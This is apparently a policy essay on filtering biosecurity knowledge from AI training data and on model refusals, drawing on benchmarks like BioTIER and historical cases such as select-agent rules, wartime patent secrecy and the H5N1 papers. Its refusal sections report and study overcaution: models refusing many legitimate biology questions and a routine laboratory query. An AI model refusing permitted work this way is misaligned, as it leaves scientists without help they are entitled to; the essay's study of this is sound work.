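The blocklist and the second classifier both flagged all 12 documents, but none of them explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and four are not about biology or medicine. The basketball page mentions that COVID-19 ended the tournament early, and the oil report discusses how a new variant might affect demand. The second classifier may have flagged the French exercises because the team had trained it only on English.

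Twelve documents are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate. The sample also took two documents from each source, even though most of the removed documents were scientific papers or ordinary web pages, so oddities like the French exercises look more common than they were.

A model loses almost nothing when the filter removes the basketball page, because many other pages cover the sport. Removing the hepatitis study matters more, and it may have been correct by the filter's own standard. O'Brien and colleagues defined harm by WMDP's biology questions, and they expected to find the matching knowledge mainly in scientific papers. A better classifier would keep the basketball page, but even a perfect one might remove some medical research like this unless the definition were narrower.

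### What general benchmarks miss

O'Brien and colleagues think their filters probably had a high rate of false alarms, yet they saw no decline in their models' general abilities. Their choice of tests helps explain why. Three of the tests cover physical common sense, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The others come from MMLU, a general knowledge test with 57 subjects. One version left out the four subjects closest to the filtered material, and another tested only high-school and college biology.

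Neither version included virology or medical genetics, because those subjects overlap with WMDP. Excluding them was reasonable for testing whether filtering damages unrelated knowledge. But a model could have lost most of its knowledge of hepatitis vaccines without scoring lower on either version.

Even when a test includes the affected field, its average score can hide the damage. Suppose 1% of a test's questions concern vaccine design, and a filter lowers a model's accuracy on them from 70% to 40%. The overall score falls by 0.3 points, which is less than the margin of error that Anthropic's team reported for its WMDP scores.

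The training setup may also have hidden some losses. For the weaker filter, the team replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged and the second classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. The models were also small and had limited knowledge. A model that would learn little advanced medicine anyway can't lose much of it to filtering, so a filter that seems harmless at this size could do more damage to a larger model.

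### How often models refuse acceptable questions

Over-inclusion is easier to count in refusals, because the person asking can see each one. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models for both kinds of error on the 542 expert-written questions in their BioTIER benchmark. The scores measure refusals by deployed systems, including any classifier that runs alongside the model. They do not measure what developers removed from training data, and a model may refuse a question it could answer well.

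The team asked each model every question ten times. Three smaller models then voted on whether each reply contained the substance of what the user wanted. A full answer with a warning counted as an answer, and general remarks on the topic counted as a refusal.

The models correctly refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the questions in the two restricted sets. Most answered more than 98% of the acceptable questions, but the lowest score was 76.3%. The test's makers now repeat it regularly, and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports a much lower score for a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

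| Model | Source | Restricted questions refused | Acceptable questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Marshall and colleagues | 5.6% | about 98% or more |
| Grok 4.20, first test | Marshall and colleagues | 80.2% | 95% to 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Marshall and colleagues | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Marshall and colleagues | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | SecureBio | about 80% | 97% to 99% |
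| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | SecureBio | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | SecureBio | about 99% | 56.7% |

Many of the acceptable questions were designed to be hard cases, and ten of their 24 themes are close to the boundary. The refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 clustered in those ten themes. Marshall and colleagues conclude that these models were too strict near the boundary but not about biology in general.

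That conclusion probably does not extend to Claude Opus 5.5 in October. If the questions are spread evenly over the themes, a model that refused everything near the boundary and answered everything else would score 58%. A score of 37.3% would then mean the system also refused some plainly harmless biology questions.

The score rose by 19 points in a week, equivalent to about 28 more of the 144 acceptable questions. SecureBio attributes the change to blocks imposed outside the model, and Anthropic said in November that it had been reducing false positives in its safety classifiers. A company can therefore reverse this kind of over-inclusion much faster than it can restore filtered text to a model.

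These figures leave it unclear how much over-refusal a developer has to accept. In the spring and summer tests, every model that refused more than 90% of the restricted questions answered fewer than 90% of the acceptable ones. But all of those models came from Anthropic, so the pattern may reflect one company's methods. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its refusal rate on the restricted questions from 45.5% to 73.5% between two tests, and its score on the acceptable ones hardly changed. Up to about that level, it seems a model can refuse more restricted questions and still answer nearly as many acceptable ones.

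BioTIER also does not measure the harm to scientists when a model refuses their questions about dual-use methods. The test treats every user as a member of the public, so a refusal raises a model's score even on its 149 questions about these methods, which verified scientists should be able to ask. Marshall and colleagues note that AI developers have not systematically adopted checks on scientists' affiliations, so a virologist may lack verified access and get no answer.

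### One refused laboratory question

The scores do not measure how a refusal affects someone's work. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) give an example from September, when they asked several models to research how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells in patient samples. Laboratories do this to remove human DNA so they can find the DNA of microbes.

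Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer the question on biosecurity grounds, but the older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered it. Quick, a molecular biologist who knows the method well, wrote the question and graded the reports. Opus 5 scored 75%, and the best reports from two of the open-weight models scored 85%. According to the paper, Claude had also once refused to explain a basic term in sequence analysis in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

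This anecdote involves one prompt and one grader, so it doesn't show how often such refusals happen. The refusal also hindered the researchers little, because one of the 85% reports took under four minutes and cost 5 cents. But they could turn to open-weight models only because those models still had the relevant knowledge. If their developers removed it from the training data under an equally broad definition, a scientist refused by one system would have fewer alternatives.

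### Research on anthrax and Ebola after 2001

Researchers have had much longer to measure how older controls have hindered science. In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the American mail, and five people died. Congress then barred certain people, including anyone convicted of a serious crime, from handling select agents. A 2002 law required laboratories that held these agents to register, and the government began checking everyone with access to them.

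In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for the effects. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws, and compared the totals with American research funding. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. Morse (2015) gives their results in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, and the last column is calculated from them.

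| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, an unregulated bacterium, also became more expensive, so the rules cannot account for the whole rise in the cost of anthrax and Ebola research. After adjusting for the *Klebsiella* increase, costs still rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

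Even these smaller figures overstate the cost of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for the type of research, or for the rising price of laboratory animals and high-containment animal experiments. Universities were also making scientists charge more of their salaries to grants. Funding for anthrax and Ebola research grew after 2001, and some of the new money probably went into equipment and training that took years to produce papers. The difference between the anthrax and Ebola figures is another reason for caution, since the same rules covered both. Ebola laboratories may already have had most of the required security, or something else may have raised the cost of anthrax research.

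Several predicted harms did not happen. CMU Portugal's announcement of the study (2010) reports no mass departure of American scientists and no sign that a few institutions came to control the field. The number of papers per year rose markedly. New scientists also arrived, but many soon left. Some of those may have been students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. International collaboration declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research.

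Counting papers alone would therefore have made the laws look harmless. Dias and colleagues found the damage only when they divided the number of papers by the money spent. Similarly, a filtered model could keep its benchmark scores while becoming less useful to people who work closest to the boundary of what counts as harmful.

About 40% of select-agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had used research funds for security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. Nearly everyone Dias and colleagues interviewed complained about paperwork. Yet in a later survey, 93% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Morse worked for the agency that runs part of the programme and helped design its original rules, but he reports evidence on both sides.

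Part of the problem was that the 2005 rules applied the same controls to every listed agent. Government advisers found that this made legitimate research on the less dangerous agents difficult. In 2010 the president ordered officials to pick out the most dangerous agents for stricter security, and a panel chose 13, so the government had in effect started grading agents by danger.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

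The select-agent rules restricted materials, but scientists could still read each other's papers. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied a restriction on knowledge. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25 of those filed. Inventors could not appeal against an order and risked prison if they violated it. At the height of the war, the orders covered more than half of the applications in some fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

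Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and ordinary patents would be misleading. Gross therefore compared secret patents with ordinary ones of the same type and year, then checked whether the difference changed with the length of the secrecy. That length varied because the government lifted nearly all the remaining secrecy orders at once, on 30 November 1945. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months.

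Among firms not doing war research, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The lost citations would mostly have come from inventions made three or four years later, and the difference then faded. Gross calls this a missing generation of follow-on inventions. This pattern suggests that secrecy delayed progress in these fields but did not permanently suppress the ideas.

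Secrecy affected the firms as well. Those with a high share of secret applications, especially small ones, were less likely to patent in the same fields again, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy may also have delayed products. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy.

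The programme did seem to keep secrets. Words from the titles of secret patents did not become much more common in books and other patents until 1945.

The 15% figure has several weaknesses. Patents did not have to list citations until 1947, so the earliest citations are missing. The surviving records identify about three quarters of the secrecy orders. A firm that stopped patenting may have kept inventing without disclosing the results. The effect also disappears when firms with war research contracts are included.

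NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary of an earlier version of the study, notes that the government sometimes let contractors share secret inventions for their work. If that is why contractors suffered less, the result supports licensing, since controlled sharing would have preserved much of the benefit. But having the government as a customer may also have protected them in other ways.

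Gross's estimate is a better guide to what might happen if hosts restricted new biological data than to the harm from filtering published text, because patent secrecy hid inventions from everyone, while a pretraining filter hides papers only from a model. But as scientists come to rely on AI, they may gradually leave fields where it is unhelpful, much as firms left fields where the government kept their patents secret. Nobody has measured whether this is happening.

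### The first weeks of a pandemic

Data restrictions that have little effect on research in most years could seriously hinder it during an outbreak. The Biosecurity Data Levels include an outbreak exception for this reason, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* argues that the exception would have been hardest to apply in the first weeks of 2020, perhaps before the expert panel had met. The essay concludes that open data matters most when the security case for restricting it is strongest.

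The essay is a thought experiment and does not estimate how long the delay would have been. The framework would have let vaccine companies apply for restricted data, so they would have faced a wait, not a ban. Governments could shorten that wait by approving vaccine developers and public-health laboratories before any outbreak. Anyone not approved in advance would still have to wait, and in a new outbreak that could include the doctors who saw the first patients.

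A pretraining filter cannot have an outbreak exception of this kind. If a developer had excluded coronavirus research in 2019, the finished model would have lacked that background in January 2020, whatever a panel decided. The developer could then have trained it on the missing papers, or users could have put them in their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used abstracts well when given them, but nobody has tested whether such a model could help design a vaccine for an unfamiliar virus.

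### Measuring the cost before fixing a boundary

Developers can estimate much of this loss before they start an expensive training run. The first step doesn't require experts, because journal titles and subject headings show which field most papers belong to. A developer can use them to calculate what share of each field a proposed filter would remove, which can reveal large losses that the overall figure would not show. In an invented example, a filter that removes 5% of all documents might remove 1% of papers on heart disease and 60% of those on vaccine design.

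The next step is to read some of the removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues found it too much work to measure a filter's full accuracy, but estimating only the share of removals that were mistakes is much easier. A random sample of 400 removed documents gives that share to within about five percentage points, however large the collection. Reading 400 from each of ten fields would take experts about 330 hours at five minutes a document. Estimating how many harmful documents the filter missed would take far more reading, because they are rare among the documents it keeps.

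To choose between two thresholds, a developer needs experts to read only the documents that one removes and the other keeps. For the two thresholds that O'Brien and colleagues tried in the last part of training, those documents made up 2.94% of the collection. If a sample of them contained almost nothing harmful, the higher threshold, which keeps them, would be the better choice.

Developers also need tests of the science closest to the boundary. Adding virology to a general benchmark would not be enough, because some of the lost knowledge is knowledge that the filter was supposed to remove. Developers could instead adapt the method of O'Brien and colleagues, who wrote questions from the abstracts in WMDP's "forget" set. Experts could pick out the removed papers that they consider harmless, and the developer could write questions from those. The difference between a filtered and an unfiltered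 model's scores would then directly measure the useful knowledge lost.

That test requires training a pair of models for each candidate boundary. Small models take less compute to train, but results from them may understate the loss because they learn less in the first place. Training pairs at several sizes would show whether the loss grows with model size, as it did for the removed subjects in earlier experiments.

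The most useful evidence about refusals would come from scientists' actual work. Marshall and colleagues plan to study what information over-cautious models withhold and what legitimate users lose as a result. A developer could add a comparison group, as Dias and colleagues did with *Klebsiella*. For instance, it could record how often virologists and heart researchers get a useful answer before and after a change to the safeguards. If only the virologists' success rate fell, the change would probably be responsible.

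The developer should decide how much loss is acceptable before seeing these results. It might decide, for example, that a filtered model can lose no more than two points on harmless questions about vaccines. Without a limit set in advance, a developer that has just paid for a large training run has a strong incentive to accept whatever loss it finds.

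## Whether the lists can be made public

Outsiders can hold a developer to a limit on lost knowledge only if they know what the developer removed. A scientist who doesn't know that "memory b cells" is on a blocklist has no reason to complain about it, and another developer can't copy an unpublished boundary. But a malicious reader can use a detailed list of dangerous knowledge to learn where to look. For that reason, the public version of the WMDP benchmark leaves out some of its biology questions.

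### Six things a developer could publish

A filter has several parts, and some are much safer to publish than others.

| Item | Whom publication helps | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Harm definition | Scientists who want to know whether it covers their work, and developers who want to use the same boundary | Little if it names broad topics, more if it describes particular techniques |
| Blocklist | Anyone looking for terms that are too common in harmless text | Shows which organisms and methods experts worry about |
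| Labelled examples | Anyone checking how the definition applies to hard cases | The harmful half is a ready-made collection of dangerous text |
| Threshold | Researchers who want to reproduce or compare filters | Almost nothing, unless the classifier is public too |
| Share of documents removed | Users and scientists judging how broad the filter is | Almost nothing |
| Error rates by field | Scientists in the worst-affected fields | May show where harmful text gets through |

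A complete, accurate classifier is riskier than most of these items, because people could use it to find dangerous text as well as to remove it. Someone could run it on a public web collection and keep only the documents with the highest scores. Publishing a classifier would therefore remove much of the expense that O'Brien and colleagues expected an attacker to face in collecting such text. A broad blocklist would be less useful to an attacker, because most of what it flags is probably harmless.

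Publishing a safety classifier that checks users' requests also lets an attacker try thousands of rewordings in private and send the real system only the one that worked. This risk matters much less for a pretraining filter, because anyone who can write dangerous text that gets past it already has the information.

Developers also have a reason to share their definitions with each other. When Marshall and colleagues compared models on BioTIER's 398 restricted questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379, so a user whom one company's model refuses can turn to another's. Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum definition of dangerous biology, which would be hard to do in secret. They also warn that uniform safeguards could all have the same blind spots.

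### What the main projects released

The two teams that described their pretraining filters in August 2025 made different choices.

| Item | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm definition | WMDP's public biology questions | An example constitution, on chemical weapons |
| Blocklist | A sample in the paper | List of named entities not published |
| Labelled examples | WMDP papers, available on registration | Not published |
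| Threshold | 0.0105 | 0.939 |
| Share of documents removed | 8.42% in the main stage | Not stated |
| Error rates by field | Not measured | Not stated |

O'Brien and colleagues also released their filtering code, training data and models. The models may be the most useful of these for anyone who wants to challenge what the filter treats as harmful. A virologist can ask a filtered and an unfiltered model the same question and compare the answers to see what knowledge the filter removed, without reading any list of dangerous terms. The unfiltered model contains some hazardous knowledge, but the model is small and far from expert.

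Researchers must register before they can download WMDP's "forget" papers. These 24,453 papers come from the scientific literature, so an attacker could find any one of them in a library. Registration mainly protects the list of papers, since an attacker without it would have to work out which ones to read.

Anthropic's unpublished list names dangerous items that call for extra caution. Chen and colleagues tried flagging documents with this list alongside their trained classifier, found no consistent improvement, and chose the classifier alone. Keeping the list secret therefore hides nothing about the final filter. The missing figure for how many documents the filter removed matters more, because without it nobody outside the company can tell whether the reduction in WMDP performance required removing one document in a thousand or one in ten.

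Marshall and colleagues published a lot about the BioTIER benchmark but withheld the name of one theme for safety. Their paper describes every theme, gives the number of questions in each and prints nine sample questions. It also reports that the withheld theme, labelled "CA-1", accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted questions that the four strictest models answered instead of refusing, and that most of the 52 models answered every question in it. Readers can see that developers share a serious gap in their safeguards, while the name would mostly help people who wanted to exploit it. A determined attacker could look for the gap by questioning the models, so withholding the name probably only gives developers time to fix it.

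The remaining questions are available on request to organisations with a record in AI safety research. Restricting access protects the test as well as the public, because a developer could train a model on published questions and get a misleadingly good score. The team also keeps some questions to itself so that it can detect such training.

Outsiders can measure refusals whether or not a company cooperates. Marshall and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 the same restricted questions in May and July 2026, and the share it refused fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A pretraining filter is much harder to study this way unless the developer releases an unfiltered model for comparison, so publishing the lists matters more for filters than for refusals.

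### The Novichok nerve agents

Governments faced a similar choice over the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, revealed its existence in a Moscow newspaper in 1992. The Russian authorities prosecuted him for disclosing state secrets but dropped the case in 1994. In 2008 he published a memoir that included chemical structures for several of the agents.

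For the next decade, the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list Novichok agents. According to leaked cables, the US State Department told its diplomats in 2009 to avoid discussing the book. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok. Both survived, but a local woman later died after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. In November 2019, the treaty's members agreed to add the agents to Schedule 1, the first change ever made to the schedules.

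Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, so the listing added the duty to declare the chemicals and accept inspections. Governments could hardly have imposed that duty without naming the chemicals. Naming them also carried little risk by 2019, since Mirzayanov's book had been on sale for 11 years and the schedules identify chemicals without explaining how to make them.

The benefit of the earlier silence is harder to judge. It did not prevent the Salisbury attack, but the British government blames that attack on Russia, which did not need a public list. Silence may have kept less capable groups from noticing the agents, but we can't know whether it prevented any attacks. For training data, the case mainly supports publishing names that are already well known, such as "Ebola", because including them in a blocklist reveals nothing. Including an obscure laboratory technique might reveal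 something.

### A secret list of patent subjects

The United States has kept another list secret for decades and does not publish the current version. Patent officials still screen applications for inventions that could harm national security, and defence agencies use the Patent Security Category Review List to tell them what to look for. If an application falls into one of the list's categories, officials refer it to the agencies, which may ask for a secrecy order.

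The Federation of American Scientists obtained a 1971 edition and put it online. Most of the categories were plainly military, but one covered solar cells that were more than 20% efficient. Many ordinary rooftop panels now exceed that figure. A referral does not always lead to a secrecy order, so the entry doesn't prove that the government suppressed any solar inventions. But because engineers in 1971 did not know the category existed, they could not point out that it might cover useful civilian work.

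Defenders of the secrecy can reply that rival governments could learn from a current list which technologies the Pentagon considers most important. That argument is fairly strong for patents, since the inventions are new and the rivals may not have thought of them. It is weaker for a filter that removes published papers, because anyone can already read them, though the list may still reveal what its compilers consider important.

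### Checking DNA orders against a hidden list

Companies that make DNA to order compare customers' requests with databases of dangerous sequences. A database's maintainers may not want to reveal all of it, and customers may not want to reveal unpublished designs. SecureDNA, a screening system developed by academic biologists and cryptographers, lets the two sides compare sequences without showing them to each other.

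In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and converts each piece x into a number, H(x).
2. It raises that number to a random power r, which disguises it, and sends the result to several key servers.
3. Each server holds one share of a secret key k. Together they return the number raised to the power k, without learning x.
4. The software removes its own disguise, which leaves H(x)ᵏ.
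5. It compares this with a database that stores each dangerous sequence y only as H(y)ᵏ.

In symbols, the software calculates:

((H(x)ʳ)ᵏ)^(1/r) = H(x)ᵏ

If x and y are the same sequence, the two numbers match. Someone who steals the database gets a set of meaningless numbers and can't test guesses against it without the key servers. Biologists can also add a newly discovered danger to the database without announcing it.

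A developer could protect a blocklist in the same way, so that authors could check whether it contained particular terms. But the method suits DNA better than text. There are about 10¹⁸ possible 30-letter DNA sequences, whereas someone could try every term in a large biology dictionary in minutes and recover most of a blocklist. The developer would have to identify users and limit how many terms each could check. DNA screening needs such limits too, since an attacker could otherwise test every virus genome in the public databases.

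Matching also works only for exact terms, whereas a classifier judges whole passages. For the classifier, a developer could let authors upload a paper and tell them whether the filter would remove it. This would require no special cryptography, though it would need the same limits on use. A virologist could find out whether the filter would remove a particular paper, but not whether it was removing half of the field.

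### What EU law asks developers to publish

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest legal duty to disclose training data. Since August 2025, developers placing new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to publish a summary of what they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists the questions they must answer.

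One section is for a general description of the measures, such as keyword lists and classifiers, that developers use to remove illegal content. Its examples of such content are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. Developers can leave out trade secrets and details of their internal practices. Ordinary virology papers are legal, so a developer who removed 10,000 of them would not have to mention it in this section.

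Another question may elicit a little more detail, since a developer who used only part of a large public dataset must indicate "the general approach to selecting those parts". A sentence saying that hazardous science was removed would probably be enough.

The summary would not reveal how much the developer removed either. On the template, the developer gives the size of the training data after processing, and for text it chooses from just three ranges. The middle range, 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, includes O'Brien and colleagues' 550 billion tokens, but also a collection a tenth or ten times that size.

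These gaps reflect the template's purpose. The Commission wrote it mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their legal rights, and chose to keep confidential precisely how developers curate data. The Commission also mentions scientific research as a benefit, but researchers can learn little about which pages a filter discarded from a list of the main websites a developer copied.

Compliance is also patchy. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) devised 242 checks for the summaries and applied them to the five they could find in January. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored 100% on the data processing section, which shows that it fully answered the template's questions there. A summary can get that score without mentioning dangerous biology.

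Large companies began publishing summaries later, and many were vague. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that Microsoft wrote that it "may use" measures to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. xAI's summary for Grok described no relevant measures in the corresponding section. By early December, the tracker in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+.

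### What the transparency index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Changes in the method may explain part of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, notes that the team made several of its requirements stricter, and some companies were new to the index. But companies also became more secretive in some respects. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

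Three of the 100 items cover the methods a company uses to process its data, the purpose of each method and how the company carries it out. A weapons filter would fall under all three. But none of them covers how much the filter removed or how often it was wrong, so a company could score full marks while scientists still knew nothing about the filter's effect on their field.

The spread of scores suggests that companies have more choice about disclosure than they sometimes imply. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that companies in that position want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may be more likely than consumers to ask what is in a product. Its score is also weak evidence about disclosure on dangerous knowledge in particular,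 since most of the index covers less sensitive matters.

### Public definitions with private examples

A developer could publish the definition in full and keep the labelled examples private. BioTIER nearly does this. American advisers proposed a similar division in 2011, when they wanted two bird flu papers published without their methods.

The main objection is that a definition doesn't settle the hard cases. O'Brien and colleagues cut their filter's removals by more than half just by raising the threshold, and someone who read only the definition would not have noticed the change.

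Publishing the harmless examples would help scientists, who mostly want to know what the developer intends to keep. A set of acceptable papers on vaccines, diagnostics and immune evasion would show them this without pointing to anything dangerous, and they could also test a finished model on those papers. Clever readers might infer roughly where the boundary was from the examples closest to it, but they would learn much less than from the harmful examples.

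### Vetted auditors

Someone still has to check the material that stays private. An outside auditor could read the whole blocklist, the harmful examples and a sample of removed documents, then publish conclusions but not the material. A few hundred removed documents from each field would be enough, so the audit could be fairly small. Auditors could work on the developer's computers to reduce the risk of a leak.

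In the EU, a regulator could take on part of this role by confidentially asking developers for the removal figures that the public template omits. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the models that pose the greatest risks.

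When review is confidential, the public has to trust the reviewers, so it matters who they are. BioTIER requires a record in AI safety research, which is a sensible way to keep the questions from attackers. But this requirement would exclude most university virologists, who are the most likely to notice that a boundary is too broad. A panel made up only of safety researchers might be good at finding harmful content that a filter missed but have trouble judging which content it should have kept.

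### Removal statistics

Publishing statistics carries the least risk and needs the least trust. A developer that had measured its removals and mistakes in each scientific field could publish the figures and update them whenever it changed the definition, blocklist or threshold. Scientists would then see a sudden rise in removals from immunology even if the written definition had not changed.

The fields would have to be fairly broad, because reporting that a filter removed 95% of the papers on one named technique would draw attention to that technique. Reporting that it removed 3% of virology papers would help nobody plan an attack. Standard subject headings from medical databases would usually be broad enough, and a developer could merge any that were too small.

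Companies may also resist because competitors could learn something from the figures about how they prepare their data. This objection is weak for a single percentage, which reveals almost nothing about how to train a better model, but stronger for a detailed breakdown of every source. A developer could address this concern by reporting only on the fields closest to the boundary, such as virology, immunology and toxicology, where wrongful removals are most likely.

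## Who sets the categories, revises them and hears appeals

Suppose a developer publishes its removal figures, and an immunologist sees that the filter dropped a third of the papers in her field. She needs someone who can change the filter's boundary and has a reason to listen to her. For AI models, that is nearly always the developer. Scientists, research funders, security agencies or an independent board could set the boundary instead, but all of them have some reason to decide badly.

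### Five candidates

Developers can act fastest because they hold the training data and can measure what each threshold removes, but their incentives are mixed. They have reason to remove too much, because newspapers will name the company if its model helps someone start an epidemic, whereas nobody is likely to trace a late vaccine to papers missing from the training data. Where removal would damage a popular skill, competition gives them reason to remove too little. Moonshot, for example, aimed only to keep its model's hacking ability from exceeding the best that already existed.

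Scientists know which papers their field depends on, and they have written workable safety rules before. In the 1970s, leading geneticists and a National Institutes of Health panel drew up the first guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. A virologist may judge correctly whether virology is dangerous, but someone else should check the answer because the virologist has a career at stake in it.

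A funder can impose conditions on thousands of laboratories without waiting for a new law, and can consult them first. Before drafting a new biosafety policy, the NIH held six regional listening sessions, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) then gave the public two months to respond to the draft. But funders would have to judge projects they chose themselves, so calling one dangerous means admitting a mistake. They also have little control over a company that trains models with its own money.

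Security agencies may know who is trying to build a weapon and what those people still lack, which would be very useful for setting a boundary. But they seldom show their evidence, and the public will blame them much more readily for an attack than for slowing research. Governments can also stretch "security" to protect themselves from criticism, as China does in its rules for chatbots.

An independent board would have no model to sell or grants to defend. But someone must still appoint and pay its members, and most people with the right expertise have worked for the laboratories, companies or agencies the board is supposed to be independent of.

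### The bird flu papers

Most of these candidates took part in a dispute over two papers in 2011 and 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The NIH had helped fund both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

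The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce its recommendation. The journals' editors were willing to cut the details if the government found a way to give them to scientists who needed them.

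Officials never found a way to share the withheld parts of the papers with only selected people. Export law was part of the difficulty. It exempts information published to everyone but not information sent to a chosen few, so publishing less of the papers could have required more export licences.

In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full. At the end of March, the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and heard new evidence, including that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. It then voted to support full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

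This could be described as a successful appeal, since the authors supplied better information and the board changed its mind within four months. But Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce that result. Even if the decision was correct, the NIH could not easily answer him, because it had funded the research and ran the board's office.

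Fouchier's own government, in the Netherlands, also told him that sending the manuscript to an American journal would be an export of controlled technology, which required a licence. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. His institution then went to court to establish that he had never needed it. In 2013 a court ruled for the government, holding that the exemption for basic research did not cover work with a practical aim. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015, three years after the paper was published, without settling whether he had needed a licence.

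American export rules exempt manuscripts that authors intend to publish, so Kawaoka did not face the same demand. An AI developer that trains models in several countries could also face rules that differ between them, if governments write their own definitions of harm.

### Rulings on one item and changes to a list

The immunologist might complain that the filter misapplied its definition to her field's papers, or that the definition itself is too broad. Older systems handle these complaints separately.

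American exporters usually classify their own goods. An exporter who is unsure can send the technical details to the Bureau of Industry and Security and ask for an official classification. Under the regulations, the bureau should answer within 14 days, though hard cases can take longer. If it is unclear whether an item belongs on the weapons list, the State Department decides. An applicant who disagrees with that decision can ask a senior official at the department to reconsider, with an answer due in 30 days, and can then appeal one level higher.

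Appeals against the Bureau of Industry and Security's own decisions go to an under secretary in the same department. Congress also exempted dual-use export decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. The system is therefore quick and fairly cheap, but exporters can seldom get a hearing outside the agency that made the decision.

A developer that let authors test their papers against its filter would offer much the same service, especially if it also named the category a paper was flagged under. This would expose plain mistakes, such as removing a page about basketball, but it wouldn't help someone who thinks the category itself is wrong.

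In 2002 Congress required the government to review the Select Agent list at least every two years, considering how badly each pathogen harms people, how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist. In January 2025 officials removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock. Scientists had complained for years that the security rules made it very hard to develop better vaccines. Even with compulsory reviews, the removal came nearly five years after officials first asked for comments on it in March 2020.

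Additions can be much faster. In November 2021 officials added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the two SARS coronaviruses through a rule that took effect immediately, and invited comments afterwards. This difference makes sense if missing a danger is worse than restricting something harmless. It also means unnecessary restrictions build up unless somebody has to look for them, and no law requires a developer to review a blocklist every two years.

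### Intrusion software

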